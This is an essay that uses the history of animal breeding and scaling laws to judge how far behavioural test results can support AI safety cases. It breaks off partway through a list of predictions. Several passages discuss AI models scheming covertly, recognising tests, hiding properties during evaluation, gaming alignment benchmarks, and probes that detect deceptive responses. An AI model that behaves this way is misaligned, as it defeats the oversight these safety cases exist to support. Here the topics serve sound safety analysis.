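# How far behavioural regularities can carry AI safety without mechanistic understanding

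## Safety arguments from behaviour, and why animal breeding is a useful comparison

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method's formal start to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Aerospace firms and carmakers also use it, and the companies that build the most capable AI models have recently started on similar documents. OpenAI's post *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", which suggests they are still far off.

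Much of the evidence in these documents concerns behaviour. A developer runs a battery of tests on a model and records the results. Often the developer also has a forecast, based on earlier and smaller models, of how capable the new one would be. If the model passes the tests and its capabilities match the forecast, the developer has shown that a pattern held for that model on those tests. But the people who have to approve or use the model want to know how it will act next month with real users, or whether the same methods will still work on its successor. Drawing those conclusions from the test results requires a further argument, which can be good or bad.

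Animal breeders have relied on arguments of this kind for far longer than AI developers. They greatly changed farm animals, and predicted much of the change, long before anyone knew what genes were made of. They also made mistakes that their records did not reveal in advance. Both the successes and the mistakes can help someone decide how much to rely on a set of test results.

### How developers make a language model

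A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes how developers build one. They start with a neural network, made of many layers of simple connected units, in which each connection has a strength called its weight. During training, the network makes predictions about examples, and when one is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

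The first and most expensive stage is pretraining. Developers train the network on enormous amounts of text for weeks or months, which produces a "base model" with broad knowledge but no particular style of behaviour. In the second stage, post-training, they train it towards behaviour they have chosen. They may show it examples of good answers, or let it produce its own answers and reward the ones they want (reinforcement learning). Developers usually alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specification.

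Nobody writes the rules by which a language model answers. If the model helps with a request it should have refused, its developers can't find the line of code responsible, as a programmer could if a payroll program paid someone twice. They have only the model's weights, which are a very large collection of numbers. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the consequence for safety engineering. Engineers can check an aircraft control system, part by part, against the specification they designed it to meet, whereas AI developers discover what a model can do after they have trained it.

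### Tests, interpretability and the safety case

Developers test AI models with behavioural evaluations, which judge a model only by what it outputs or does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports dozens of these results, on weapons-related biology and chemistry, hacking, harmful requests, and the model's conduct when it operates a computer by itself. In one group of tests, run without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products, the model had the highest rate of helping with benign and dual-use security work of any model in the comparison, and the lowest rate of refusing malicious requests. Both figures are useful to a buyer or a regulator, and measuring them doesn't require knowing why the model behaves that way.

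Such figures may not carry over to real use. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that performance before release does not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk afterwards.

Interpretability research reads or explains the inside of AI models. It studies the weights and the activations, which are the numbers that pass through the network while it processes a particular input. Sometimes the research explains a behaviour, but more often it produces a measurement that correlates with the behaviour, a difference that matters below.

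A safety case ties evidence of any sort to a conclusion. Lee and colleagues set out the usual anatomy. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, evidence is an artefact such as a set of test results, and the argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. Google DeepMind published a case of this form for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a team of outside reviewers summarised and criticised it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Cut down to its skeleton, the case runs:

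- **Claim:** Gemini 2.5 Pro, in use inside the company, lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend.
- **Argument:** To cause such harm a model would need both stealth on a par with the most skilled humans and situational awareness, a working grasp of its own circumstances. This model does not have both.
- **Evidence:** The model's results on proxy tasks, stand-ins for real situations, that measure stealth and situational awareness. The first half of the argument rests on published literature and DeepMind's own analysis of the threat.

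The reviewers, six people working about a day a week for three months, observe that the case depends heavily on behavioural evaluations. But one of their most telling objections is to the argument rather than the tests. They say that severe harm does not always require stealth. Nobody was hiding anything in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, or in August 2012, when a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

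The second example is weaker than the reviewers suggest, because their own threshold for severe financial harm is $1 billion. But the CrowdStrike outage exceeds that threshold, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone, and one good counter-example is enough to weaken a claim about what harm requires. If the reviewers are right, a model could fail every stealth test, as DeepMind hopes it will, and still be able to cause severe harm.

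Feakins and colleagues object more broadly that AI safety cases rely on tests at the moment of release. They write that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout their development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". The comparison is fair, but it involves two separate requirements. The first is an understanding of the parts, which aircraft engineers have and AI developers mostly lack. The second is care at every stage of development, which doesn't require a theory of how the model works internally. For example, developers can change the training so that a model never acquires a dangerous skill.

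Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out its reasoning about misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) as a series of numbered claims. One is that severe, unnoticed misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Anthropic first supports this claim with its experience of earlier Anthropic models, just as a breeder judges a young bull by its ancestors. It also offers an assessment of the current models and evidence from training processes that it designed to go wrong. The limitations it lists include that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise they are being tested (evaluation awareness) more often than the company believes.

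In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She adds that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. She proposes publishing more evidence, though that would still leave open what each piece of evidence can show.

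### Three kinds of knowledge

Animal breeding is a useful comparison because people have had three different kinds of knowledge about the same animals. A trait is an observable or measurable characteristic, such as coat colour or milk yield. A gene is a stretch of DNA that parents pass to their offspring and that influences traits, usually by carrying the instructions for a protein. Selective breeding means choosing which animals become parents based on their traits or those of their relatives.

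A behavioural regularity is a stable, measured pattern in what a system does, which people can use for prediction without knowing what produces it. In the standard example, milk records show that some bulls' daughters consistently give more milk than others', so a farmer can use the records to choose bulls. Milk yield is not behaviour in the usual sense, but the logic is the same. A language model's test scores are also knowledge of this kind.

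A mechanism-free model is a formula that uses patterns in measured quantities to predict outputs, without describing the parts that produce those outputs. One example is the breeder's equation, which predicts how much a trait's average will change in one generation of selection. The scaling laws that AI developers use are also mechanism-free, since they predict a model's performance from its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used to train it.

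People can also use evidence from inside a system purely as a statistical signal. A genetic marker is a position in the DNA that laboratories can read cheaply and use to track inheritance, whether or not it affects the trait. *Advancements in Animal Breeding* (Panigrahi, Rajawat and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of Murrah buffaloes that linked 23 chromosomal regions to milk yield. A breeder can use markers in such regions to select young animals years before they give milk, without knowing which nearby gene affects yield or what it does.

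The counterpart in AI is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect some property. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites probes that caught 95–99% of strategically deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. This accuracy is impressive, and it comes with no account of how the model produces a deceptive response.

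Seth and Sankarapu classify probes as "mechanistic" evidence, along with methods that alter the model's internals to see what happens. Animal breeding gives a reason to separate the two. A genetic marker predicts milk yield because it sits near a gene that affects yield, but in another breed the marker may not accompany the same version of the gene. A breeder who knows only the marker gets no warning of this. A probe can stop working for similar reasons when the model or the inputs change.

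Internal evidence is still valuable in its own right because it expands what an assessor can observe. Two models may give identical answers on every test and still differ in their activations. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that records of internal states might therefore distinguish models that behavioural tests cannot, though this is not guaranteed.

Mechanistic understanding is a causal account of how internal parts produce a behaviour, one that researchers have tested by changing those parts. Belgian Blue cattle are exceptionally muscular, and breeders had selected for the trait by eye for generations. A protein called myostatin normally limits muscle growth. In 1997 geneticists disabled the myostatin gene in mice, and the mice grew much heavier muscles. That same year researchers found that Belgian Blues have a mutation that breaks the same gene.

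Some AI results have this shape. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced the circuit, or chain of internal steps, by which a model named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found patterns of activation that stood for Texas and pushed the model towards "Austin". When they replaced these with the patterns for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This small result covers one kind of question in one model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, similarly cautions that locating the internal directions and layers on which refusals depend, as researchers have done in particular families of models, does not certify that any of those models is safe overall.

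### Breeding as a long trial of control without mechanism

The dates make breeding an unusually long experiment in the first kind of knowledge, followed by a shorter one in the second.

| Date | Event | What people knew about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| 18th century | Robert Bakewell (1726–1795), an English farmer, breeds livestock systematically for particular traits | That offspring resemble their parents |
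| 1900 | Botanists rediscover the laws that Gregor Mendel had worked out from peas | That inheritance comes in discrete units of unknown material |
| 1918 to the 1930s | R. A. Fisher, Sewall Wright and J. B. S. Haldane work out the mathematics of inheritance in populations | How many small unseen causes could add up to a smoothly varying trait |
| 1953 | James Watson and Francis Crick describe the structure of DNA | What genes physically are |
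| Late 2000s | Dairy breeders take up genomic selection | Thousands of markers, with the function of most unknown |

Breeders practised selection throughout the roughly two centuries between Bakewell's work and the discovery of DNA's structure. Once laboratories could read DNA, breeders at first hoped to find the important genes and select on them one by one, but economically important traits mostly turned out to depend on a great many genes with small effects. Genomic selection, which the dairy industry adopted worldwide, gives each animal a score summed over markers across its whole genome, without requiring knowledge of what any marker does. Panigrahi and colleagues report that it is expected to double the rate of genetic gain in milk production. So far, the biggest practical benefit of reading animals' DNA has come from better prediction, with explanation contributing in only a minority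 of traits.

AI developers should not take too much comfort from this. Breeders began with animals that already worked, changed them slowly, and had years to notice problems. Cows also do not recognise that their milk yield is being recorded and produce more in response. Language models can sometimes tell a test from real use, and Seth and Sankarapu point out that a model which hides a property during evaluation leaves the same behavioural record as a model that never had it. Breeders did not face this problem, so their history does not show how to guard against it.

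Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, disagree about the comparison. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) called breeding a better and more hopeful analogy for AI training than natural selection. Critics reply that selective breeding controls only the traits somebody thought to measure, and that an AI model can vary in many more ways than a dog or a cow.

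For a particular safety argument, the comparison is most useful as a source of checks. In the order in which an assessor would want to make them, they are:

1. Does the regularity predict the next step, whether that is the next generation of animals or the next model?
2. What else changed along with the trait that people were selecting?
3. Does the pattern survive a change of conditions, such as new users, new tools or further training?
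4. How rare a failure could the tests have missed?
5. Is the model responding to the task, or to the fact that it is under test?
6. Which measurements from inside the model would help, and do they need to explain the behaviour or only to predict it?
7. What can the finished argument claim, for which uses, and for how long?

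## Predicting one step ahead: what breeders could do without genes

By the late 1930s, breeders could use the breeder's equation to predict what the offspring of chosen parents would be like on average, using only two measured quantities. The equation has predicted well over one generation, fairly well over several, and poorly over dozens.

### Bakewell and the value of measurement

People kept farm animals for thousands of years without improving them much. *Origins of Innovation*, a review of Russell's 1986 history of early English animal breeding, gives some of the reasons. Farmers often ate or sold their best animals and left the worst to reproduce, because they thought feeding and care mattered more than parentage. When they did choose which animals to breed, they tended to follow fashions in colour or shape. Horse breeders believed only the father counted, so they didn't race their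 mares and couldn't tell which ones were fast.

The 18th-century farmer Robert Bakewell measured his animals and selected them for fast growth and fatness, which brought the most profit. He kept joints from earlier animals in jars to compare with later ones. He also hired out his males to other farmers and observed the offspring. A ram may be large only because he ate well, so his offspring are better evidence of what he passes on than his own size is.

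Bakewell's achievement is hard to measure. He left no records, and Russell doubts that Bakewell's sheep turned food into meat any better than their ancestors had. Bakewell also irrigated his fields, gave his animals excellent pasture and treated them gently, which could have produced finer sheep without any genetic change. The reviewer still thinks the genetic gains were probably large, since selection tends to work fastest at the start. A proper test would raise Bakewell's sheep beside ordinary sheep on the same pasture, but his breed has died out or merged into others.

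Choosing parents carefully was not enough if breeders judged them by the wrong criteria. In the Netherlands, milk yields hardly rose for decades in the first half of the 20th century, although commercial breeders were selecting cattle throughout. By the 1940s and 1950s, according to Theunissen's *Breeding Without Mendelism*, Dutch scientists blamed the breeders' habit of judging animals by outward appearance. They recommended progeny testing, which for a dairy bull means measuring his daughters' milk yields.

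### Galton, Fisher and Lush

In 1886 the scientist Francis Galton published the heights of 928 adult children and their 205 pairs of parents. When he plotted the children's heights against the average of their two parents (the "midparent"), the points lay around a straight line with a slope of about two-thirds, so parents three inches taller than average had children about two inches taller than average. Galton called this shift toward the average "regression", a word statisticians still use for fitting a line to data. *The "New Synthesis"* (Barton, 2022) points out that he also noticed that the spread among offspring did not depend on their parents' values, so tall couples' children had a higher average height but varied around it by the same amount as other children.

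Mendel's laws, rediscovered by botanists in 1900, seemed to contradict this because his peas were either green or yellow, while human height varies continuously. Mendel's followers and Galton's argued bitterly for years about which account of inheritance was right.

R. A. Fisher showed in 1918 that if many separate genes each add a little to a trait or take a little away, the trait varies smoothly, much as the number of heads varies from one set of a hundred coin tosses to the next. He also worked out how strongly relatives should then resemble each other. In the simplest case, half-siblings should resemble each other half as strongly as full siblings. He divided the variation in a trait into components, which breeders could estimate from the records of relatives without identifying any genes.

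Jay Lush, an American specialist in animal breeding, brought the theory to farms. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* (Walsh and Lynch, 2018) credits him with popularising the breeder's equation in 1937, though parts of it appear in work by the statistician Karl Pearson from 1903. Luckily, artificial insemination became available in the late 1930s, so a single bull could father thousands of daughters across many herds. One farmer's generous feeding no longer distorted the bull's record much, because most of the bull's daughters lived on other farms.

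### Heritability and the breeder's equation

When a ewe is heavier than the rest of her flock, some of the difference comes from genes whose effects add up. Geneticists call this part her breeding value, and she passes on half of it to each lamb. The rest comes from feeding, illness, luck, and particular combinations of genes, which reproduction largely breaks up.

Heritability compares the two across a whole population. It is the variance in breeding values divided by the total variance in the trait:

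h² = V_A / V_P

Hill (2010), in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, remarks that many people misunderstand this ratio. A heritability of 0.3 means that breeding values account for 30% of the variance in weight across a flock, not that 30% of a particular sheep's weight comes from its genes. The figure can also change for the same trait. Suppose breeding values in a flock have a variance of 30 and everything else contributes 70, so that h² is 0.3. If the farmer then feeds the sheep more evenly and halves that 70 to 35, h² rises to 30/65, or 0.46, although no gene has changed.

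The breeder's equation follows from Galton's line. Write μ for the flock's mean, P for the average measurement of two parents, and b for the slope:

offspring = μ + b × (P − μ) + error

The slope of such a line equals the covariance of the parents' average and the offspring (how far they vary together) divided by the variance of the parents' average. Because each parent passes on half its breeding value, the covariance is V_A/2. Averaging two unrelated parents halves the variance to V_P/2. The slope is therefore V_A/V_P, which is the heritability. This result assumes that parents pair at random and that relatives don't also resemble each other because they live in the same conditions.

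Now take the average over only those parents whom the breeder has chosen. The errors average out to zero. The average of P − μ is the selection differential, S, meaning how far the chosen parents exceed the flock. The offspring's average minus μ is the response, R. So:

R = h² × S

Suppose a flock averages 100 on some measure of growth, and the farmer breeds from animals that average 110. The selection differential is 10. If the heritability is 0.3, the predicted response is 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the offspring should average 103. The parents' other seven points of extra growth came from good grazing, luck and favourable combinations of genes, which the lambs don't inherit.

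The equation also lets a farmer compare plans. If the farmer selects only among the rams and lets every ewe breed, the differential is 5, the average of 10 for the rams and 0 for the ewes, and the lambs should average 101.5. Choosing a smaller share of the flock as parents raises the predicted gain. In a flock with a standard deviation of 10 points, breeding from the best quarter gives a differential of 12.7 and a predicted gain of 3.8 points. Breeding from the best 5% gives a differential of 20.6 and a predicted gain of 6.2 points.

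Walsh and Lynch give three conditions for the prediction to hold. First, the line relating offspring to parents must be straight. If it curves, parents who all score 110 will have offspring with a different average from those of a group in which half score 90 and half 130, though the selection differential is the same. Second, the flock's mean must be one that would not have changed without selection. Third, the number of offspring each parent leaves must not depend on an unmeasured quality that also affects those offspring.

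Even when the lines are straight, one overall slope can hide differences between the sexes. Walsh and Lynch give an example from Coyne and Beecham, who measured in 1987 how closely fruit fly offspring followed each parent in the number of bristles on the abdomen. The slopes were 0.32 to 0.40 for mothers and daughters, mothers and sons, and fathers and daughters, but only 0.13 for fathers and sons. Suppose an experimenter picks fathers with two bristles more than average and mothers with one fewer. The parents together average half a bristle above the mean, so the simple equation predicts a small rise in all the offspring. The separate slopes instead give a predicted rise of 0.48 of a bristle in daughters and a fall of 0.13 in sons. Experimenters can correct the prediction by measuring each slope separately, which requires no knowledge of the genes.

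### Why a false assumption predicts well

To use the equation again next year, a breeder needs next year's heritability. Selection changes how common different versions of genes are, which changes the variance, and in principle nobody can calculate the new variance without knowing the effect and frequency of every gene.

Geneticists avoid the problem with the infinitesimal model, usually traced to Fisher. The model assumes infinitely many genes, inherited independently, each with an infinitely small effect on the trait. Hill calls it practical but "biologically unrealistic".

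A small calculation shows why it works anyway. LibreTexts' *The Response to Phenotypic Selection* describes a population in which the average individual carries 100 of a possible 200 "up" versions of the genes for a trait. The individuals that survive selection carry 108 on average, and so will their offspring. The trait has changed noticeably, but the frequency of each "up" version has only risen from 50% to 54%. The variance a gene contributes is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the frequency, and this falls from 0.250 to 0.248. Less than 1% of the variation is lost, so the breeder can select again with almost the same heritability. If one gene controlled the trait, a breeder could select just the quarter of the population with two "up" copies, and the next generation would have no variation left to select on.

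So the model needs many genes, but not infinitely many. Barton argues that its conditions are looser still, and that it can hold even when genes interact. It does require the variation in the population to be small compared with what selection could eventually produce from it. A sheep's weight then gives very little information about which genes the sheep carries, because a vast number of combinations produce the same weight. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules for a similar reason.

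Hill and a colleague fitted models to a collection of long selection experiments, comparing the response by generation 50 with the response in the first generation. Realistic models, in which some genes had large effects, fitted well. The infinitesimal model is certainly false, but with an allowance for new mutations it fitted almost as well, so the data could hardly distinguish it from models that might be true. Similarly, a correct forecast of a language model's test scores may be useful, but it is weak support for any theory of what goes on inside the model.

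### Testing the equation on flies

In 1957, Clayton, Morris and Robertson published a study that Hill describes as classical. They selected on the number of abdominal bristles in a large population of fruit flies, a trait that has no commercial value but is easy to count. They began by estimating its heritability separately from parents and offspring, full siblings, and half-siblings. Fisher's theory implies that these estimates should agree, and they did, with an average of 0.52.

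The experimenters then selected flies for more or fewer bristles over seven generations and compared the results with their predictions. The agreement was fair. But lines selected in the same way for more bristles diverged, and lines selected for fewer changed less than predicted because they lost genetic variation within two or three generations. The predictions were also more accurate under intense selection than under milder selection, when the flies changed less than the equation implied.

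Clayton and Robertson then continued the experiment and reported in *An experimental check on quantitative genetical theory. II* (1957) that the response had slowed considerably in many lines after twenty generations, though some kept responding until the thirtieth. In many lines it stopped abruptly while genetic variation was still present. One possible cause is that the most extreme animals leave fewer offspring, so natural selection cancels the experimenter's choices. The heritability measured at the start could not be used to predict when the response would stop.

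In another experiment on bristle number in the same species, the flies changed much more. Yoo (1980), in *Long-term selection for a quantitative character in large replicate populations*, selected for more bristles in six lines for 86 to 89 generations, each with 50 pairs of parents. The lines responded for at least 75 generations, and their total response was 51 times that of the first generation. Multiplying the first generation's gain by the number of generations would have predicted around 86 times, which is about two-thirds too high. A forecast based on the lines that stopped in 1957 would have been far too low.

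Theorists disagree about how well they can predict the response to selection over many generations. Walsh (2016) argues in *Univariate and Multivariate Selection* that heritability in the starting population is usually enough to predict a few generations, but that the initial variances have essentially no predictive power in the long term. Barton is more optimistic. Under the infinitesimal model, the total response can be at most 2N_e times the response in the first generation, where N_e is roughly the number of animals that effectively contribute genes to each generation. He writes that this limit fits observations remarkably well. The two views are partly compatible, because the limit is useful to know but a breeder can't use it to predict how far the flock will have changed by generation 30.

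### Testing it on sheep

Flies breed in a couple of weeks, but a similar test on sheep takes decades. The Animal Breeding Research Organisation in Edinburgh started one in 1956 and kept three lines of Scottish Blackface sheep until 1974, each with about 270 ewes and 10 rams. It bred one line for long cannon bones (in the lower leg) relative to body weight at eight weeks, and another for short ones. In the third line, the control, it chose parents at random. If all three lines changed together, the cause was the weather or the grass, not the selection.

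To check such a prediction, geneticists rearrange the breeder's equation and divide the response they observed by the selection differential they applied. The result is called the realised heritability. Atkins (1984), in *The Estimation of Responses to Selection in Hill Sheep*, obtained 0.52, with a standard error of 0.02. The estimate from unselected relatives was 0.56, with a standard error of 0.04. Some of this small gap was expected, because selected parents resemble each other, which temporarily reduces the variation among their offspring. Atkins calculates that in sheep the realised heritability should settle at about 90% of the original value. Thompson and Atkins (1994), in *Sources of information for estimating heritability from selection experiments*, obtain 0.57 after correcting for this effect.

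The match is slightly less impressive than it looks, because the 0.56 was only partly a forecast. It drew on the control line, which ran alongside the selected ones, as well as on the flock from before the experiment. When Thompson and Atkins reanalysed the sheep with a newer method, the control line alone gave an estimate of 0.70, while the difference between the long-boned and short-boned lines still gave 0.57. A breeder could have planned well enough with either figure.

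Atkins also collected results from other sheep experiments. These are four on Australian Merinos, with standard errors:

| Trait | Heritability estimated from relatives | Realised heritability |
|---|---|---|
| Crimp (waviness) of the wool | 0.47 ± 0.11 | 0.46 ± 0.03 |
| Weight at weaning | 0.18 ± 0.06 | 0.25 ± 0.03 |
| Skin wrinkle | 0.50 ± 0.07 | 0.36 ± 0.04 |
| Fleece weight, selected upwards | 0.47 ± 0.07 | 0.24 ± 0.04 |

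Chance could account for the differences in crimp, weaning weight and perhaps skin wrinkle. It is a less likely explanation for fleece weight, where the gap of 0.23 is nearly three times its standard error. A farmer who relied on the fleece weight estimate would have got about half the improvement it implied. Breeders who selected another Merino flock mainly for fleece weight expected gains of about 2% a year and got 1% a year for 15 years.

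A different sort of failure occurred in Welsh Mountain sheep, which experimenters scored for coat type at birth. The realised heritability reached 0.9 when the flock's average was in the middle of the scoring range and fell towards zero near either end, where the scale had little room left to record further change. AI developers meet the same problem when models approach full marks on a test, because the score can no longer show further improvement.

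According to Atkins, researchers may have started 60 or more sheep selection experiments worldwide, but many never reported results, so nobody can tell whether the published ones are typical. For the same reason, someone judging an AI developer's record of successful forecasts should ask how many forecasts the developer made and whether it wrote them down before seeing the results.

### Sheridan's objection and James's reply

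In 1988 Sheridan reviewed experiments in every animal species for which both an estimated and a realised heritability existed. He concluded that the two did not agree strongly. James replied in 1990 that sampling error appeared to be a major cause of the discrepancy, and Hill also thinks Sheridan allowed too little for it.

Sampling error is unusually large in these experiments, and measuring more animals removes only part of it. A line of sheep descends from perhaps ten rams a year, and chance partly determines which of their genes reach the next generation. The line therefore drifts, and the drift accumulates over generations. An experimenter with a single line cannot tell how much of its change was due to drift. Many early experimenters ignored this problem and published error margins that were too narrow, so results consistent with the theory seemed to contradict it.

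Thompson and Atkins add that the two figures do not measure quite the same thing. Heritability estimated from an unselected flock strictly applies only to that flock before selection starts. The realised figure comes from several generations later, when inbreeding and selection have reduced the variance, so some disagreement between the two is not evidence against the theory.

James's reply is convincing for many of the cases, but if the errors are wide enough to account for most of the misses, they also make many of the apparent successes unimpressive. Hill more or less accepts this. He describes much of the evidence as inconclusive, since it fails to reject even the infinitesimal model. In his own group's tests on mice, the model predicted food intake in one line rather poorly but predicted body fat in another excellently, even though fatness changed fourfold.

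### A line that did not respond

Medaka, a small Japanese fish, responded in only one direction when bred for both larger and smaller body size, and sampling error does not seem to explain why. Le Rouzic, Renneville and colleagues (2020), in *Unidirectional response to bidirectional selection on body size II. Quantitative genetics*, started from 100 wild fish and formed three lines. For six generations they bred from the largest fish in one line and the smallest in another, and ignored size in the third. They measured every fish at about 75 days, more than 5,000 in all, and recorded nearly every parent.

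The Large line grew about a millimetre longer than the control line, almost all of it in the first two generations. The Small line did not shrink. By the sixth generation its fish averaged 19.63 mm, against 19.80 mm in the control line, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The team had estimated a heritability of 0.30 from unselected fish, but the realised heritability was 0.06 in the Large line and −0.03 in the Small line.

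The team simulated drift through the fishes' actual family tree, since drift was the obvious explanation with only one line in each direction. The simulated drift could not produce a gap that large. They then considered thirteen possible explanations that Walsh and Lynch's textbook gives for lopsided responses and found none of them convincing on its own.

The design may have affected the result, because fish that had not matured by 75 days could not become parents, so the experimenters were selecting for early maturity as well as for size. The two traits share genes, and maturity moved in the opposite direction to the predictions. Le Rouzic and colleagues accept that the theory usually predicts short-term changes well when breeders select a single trait. Its record is poorer when selection acts on several traits at once, and in wild populations even predictions for one trait may fail. The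 medaka result is therefore less damaging to ordinary breeding, but it should worry anyone who relies on a forecast alone. The control line's records showed plenty of heritable variation in size and gave no sign that the Small line's size would not change.

### What breeders achieved

Compared with these mixed tests, the practical results are overwhelming. The clearest come from broilers, which are chickens that farmers raise for meat. In an experiment that Johnsson (2023), in *Genomics in animal breeding from the perspectives of matrices and molecules*, describes, Zuidhof and colleagues compared a commercial broiler from 2005 with birds from two populations that breeders had stopped selecting in 1957 and 1978. They kept all three in the same environment and gave them the same feed. At eight weeks the average weights were:

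| Genetics from | Average weight at eight weeks |
|---|---|
| 1957 | 0.9 kg |
| 1978 | 1.8 kg |
| 2005 | 4.2 kg |

Nobody can make this comparison for Bakewell's sheep. Feed and housing were equal, so the difference comes from breeding. It amounts to a little over 3% a year, compounded, both before and after 1978. The company that bred the 2005 bird began using genomic selection only in 2012, so breeders achieved all of this with measurements and pedigrees.

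Dairy cattle have also changed greatly, though the evidence is less direct. American Holstein cows averaged 5,859 kg of milk a year in 1957, and Hill charts a "spectacular" genetic improvement since then, separately from the gains due to feeding and management. The breeders' main tool was best linear unbiased prediction, a statistical method that scores each animal from its own records and those of all its relatives while correcting for differences such as the year. Hill says the trend agrees with the predictions of this method and the infinitesimal model.

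That agreement deserves some caution, because analysts separated the genetic part from the rest statistically, without raising a 1957 herd beside a modern one. Atkins points out that in sheep selected without a control line, the genetic trend that such methods find depends heavily on the heritability the analyst assumed. Hill knows of no experiment that formally tested the whole procedure in living animals, and he asks whether that matters if the method works in practice. It probably doesn't matter to a farmer who wants more milk and can measure the yield, but someone who has to rely on the method's predictions before seeing the results has more reason to want the experiment.

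Plant breeders have the longest record. In 1896, four years before the rediscovery of Mendel's laws, C. G. Hopkins began selecting maize at the University of Illinois for high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein in the kernel. His successors continued the work, and *From Means to QTL* (Dudley, 2007) reports that they had completed 106 generations by 2005.

### The conditions behind the success

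Nobody in 1957 predicted a 4.2 kg broiler from the heritability of growth. Breeders made dozens of small predictions, one after another, and corrected each with the next set of measurements. Their success depended on conditions that an AI developer may or may not have:

- They had many comparable individuals. The Blackface experiment began with lambs from 1,600 ewes of one breed on similar land, and Hill still complains that the scientific literature is "awash with poor estimates" of heritability because most datasets are too small. A developer who wants to forecast the next model has only a handful of earlier ones, and they often differ in design, size and training data all at once.
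- They took small steps. In the worked example the flock moves by 3 points when individual sheep already vary by 10 or more, so most of the new lambs fall within the range that the farmer has seen before. Predictions went wrong more often as breeders looked further ahead.
- They measured again in every generation. An error in the estimated heritability affected one year's plans and then showed up in the next year's weights. This works only if the new measurements arrive before the breeder has to commit to the next step.
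- They could measure the thing they wanted. A farmer can weigh a chicken or a churn of milk. The Dutch breeders who judged cattle by appearance show how little selection may achieve with a poor substitute, and many of the properties that matter in AI safety, such as honesty when nobody is checking, have no equivalent of the weighing scale.
- They could afford mistakes. When a ram turned out badly, the farmer sent him to the butcher and hired another. The medaka that refused to shrink cost their keepers nearly three years of work and did no harm to anyone else. For a model whose failure could cause severe harm, an error that appears only in the next round of measurements may already have been too expensive.

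## Predicting the next model: what scaling laws forecast and what they leave out

Scaling laws are AI developers' counterpart to the breeder's equation, and the best of them have made very accurate predictions. They predict most accurately how well a model guesses the next word, but a safety case has to cover what the model could do and would do.

### The loss formula

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities it assigns to the correct tokens (words or pieces of words) in a body of text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave each 10% would have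 a loss of 2.30. Researchers also call this number cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity.

The best-known formula for it comes from DeepMind. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters (another name for weights), and fitted their losses with this equation:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the predicted loss.
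- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data.
- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict every next word.
- A and α fix how much loss the model's limited size adds, and how fast that amount shrinks as the model grows.
- B and β do the same for limited data.

The team tested its conclusions by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the published constants, the size term is 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 = 0.083 and the data term is 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 0.163. Adding E (1.69) gives a predicted loss of about 1.94. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher was four times as large but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, and its predicted loss is 1.99. The two models took roughly the same computing power to train, so the formula implies that DeepMind had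 made Gopher too big for its data. Chinchilla did perform better, by more than seven percentage points on a broad exam-style benchmark.

However, the constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data from a chart in DeepMind's paper and refitted the formula. They had noticed that the original error margins were far too narrow, because margins that tight would have required over 600,000 training runs and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500.

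| | Original fit (2022) | Corrected fit (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.8172 |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.34 | 482.01 and 0.3478 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.28 | 2085.43 and 0.3658 |
| Predicted loss for Gopher | 1.993 | 2.000 |
| Predicted loss for Chinchilla | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| Predicted loss with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and data | 1.814 | 1.886 |

For models of the size DeepMind had trained, the choice of fit hardly matters. For a model ten times larger, with ten times the data, the two predictions are about twice as far apart as they are for Chinchilla. Breeders had the same problem when they predicted many generations ahead.

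Developers can predict a new model's loss from computing power better than they can predict anything else about it. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes an accurate forecast of that model's final loss, made shortly after training began and based on models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. All the smaller models were trained with the same method as GPT-4, which is an important condition for such a forecast.

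### The chain from computing power to conduct

Suppose a company wants to argue, before it trains its next model, that the model will not break into a bank's computers. It has to make four predictions, each of which relies on the one before:

1. From the planned computing power, it predicts the model's loss.
2. From the loss, it predicts scores on tasks, such as exercises in finding software flaws.
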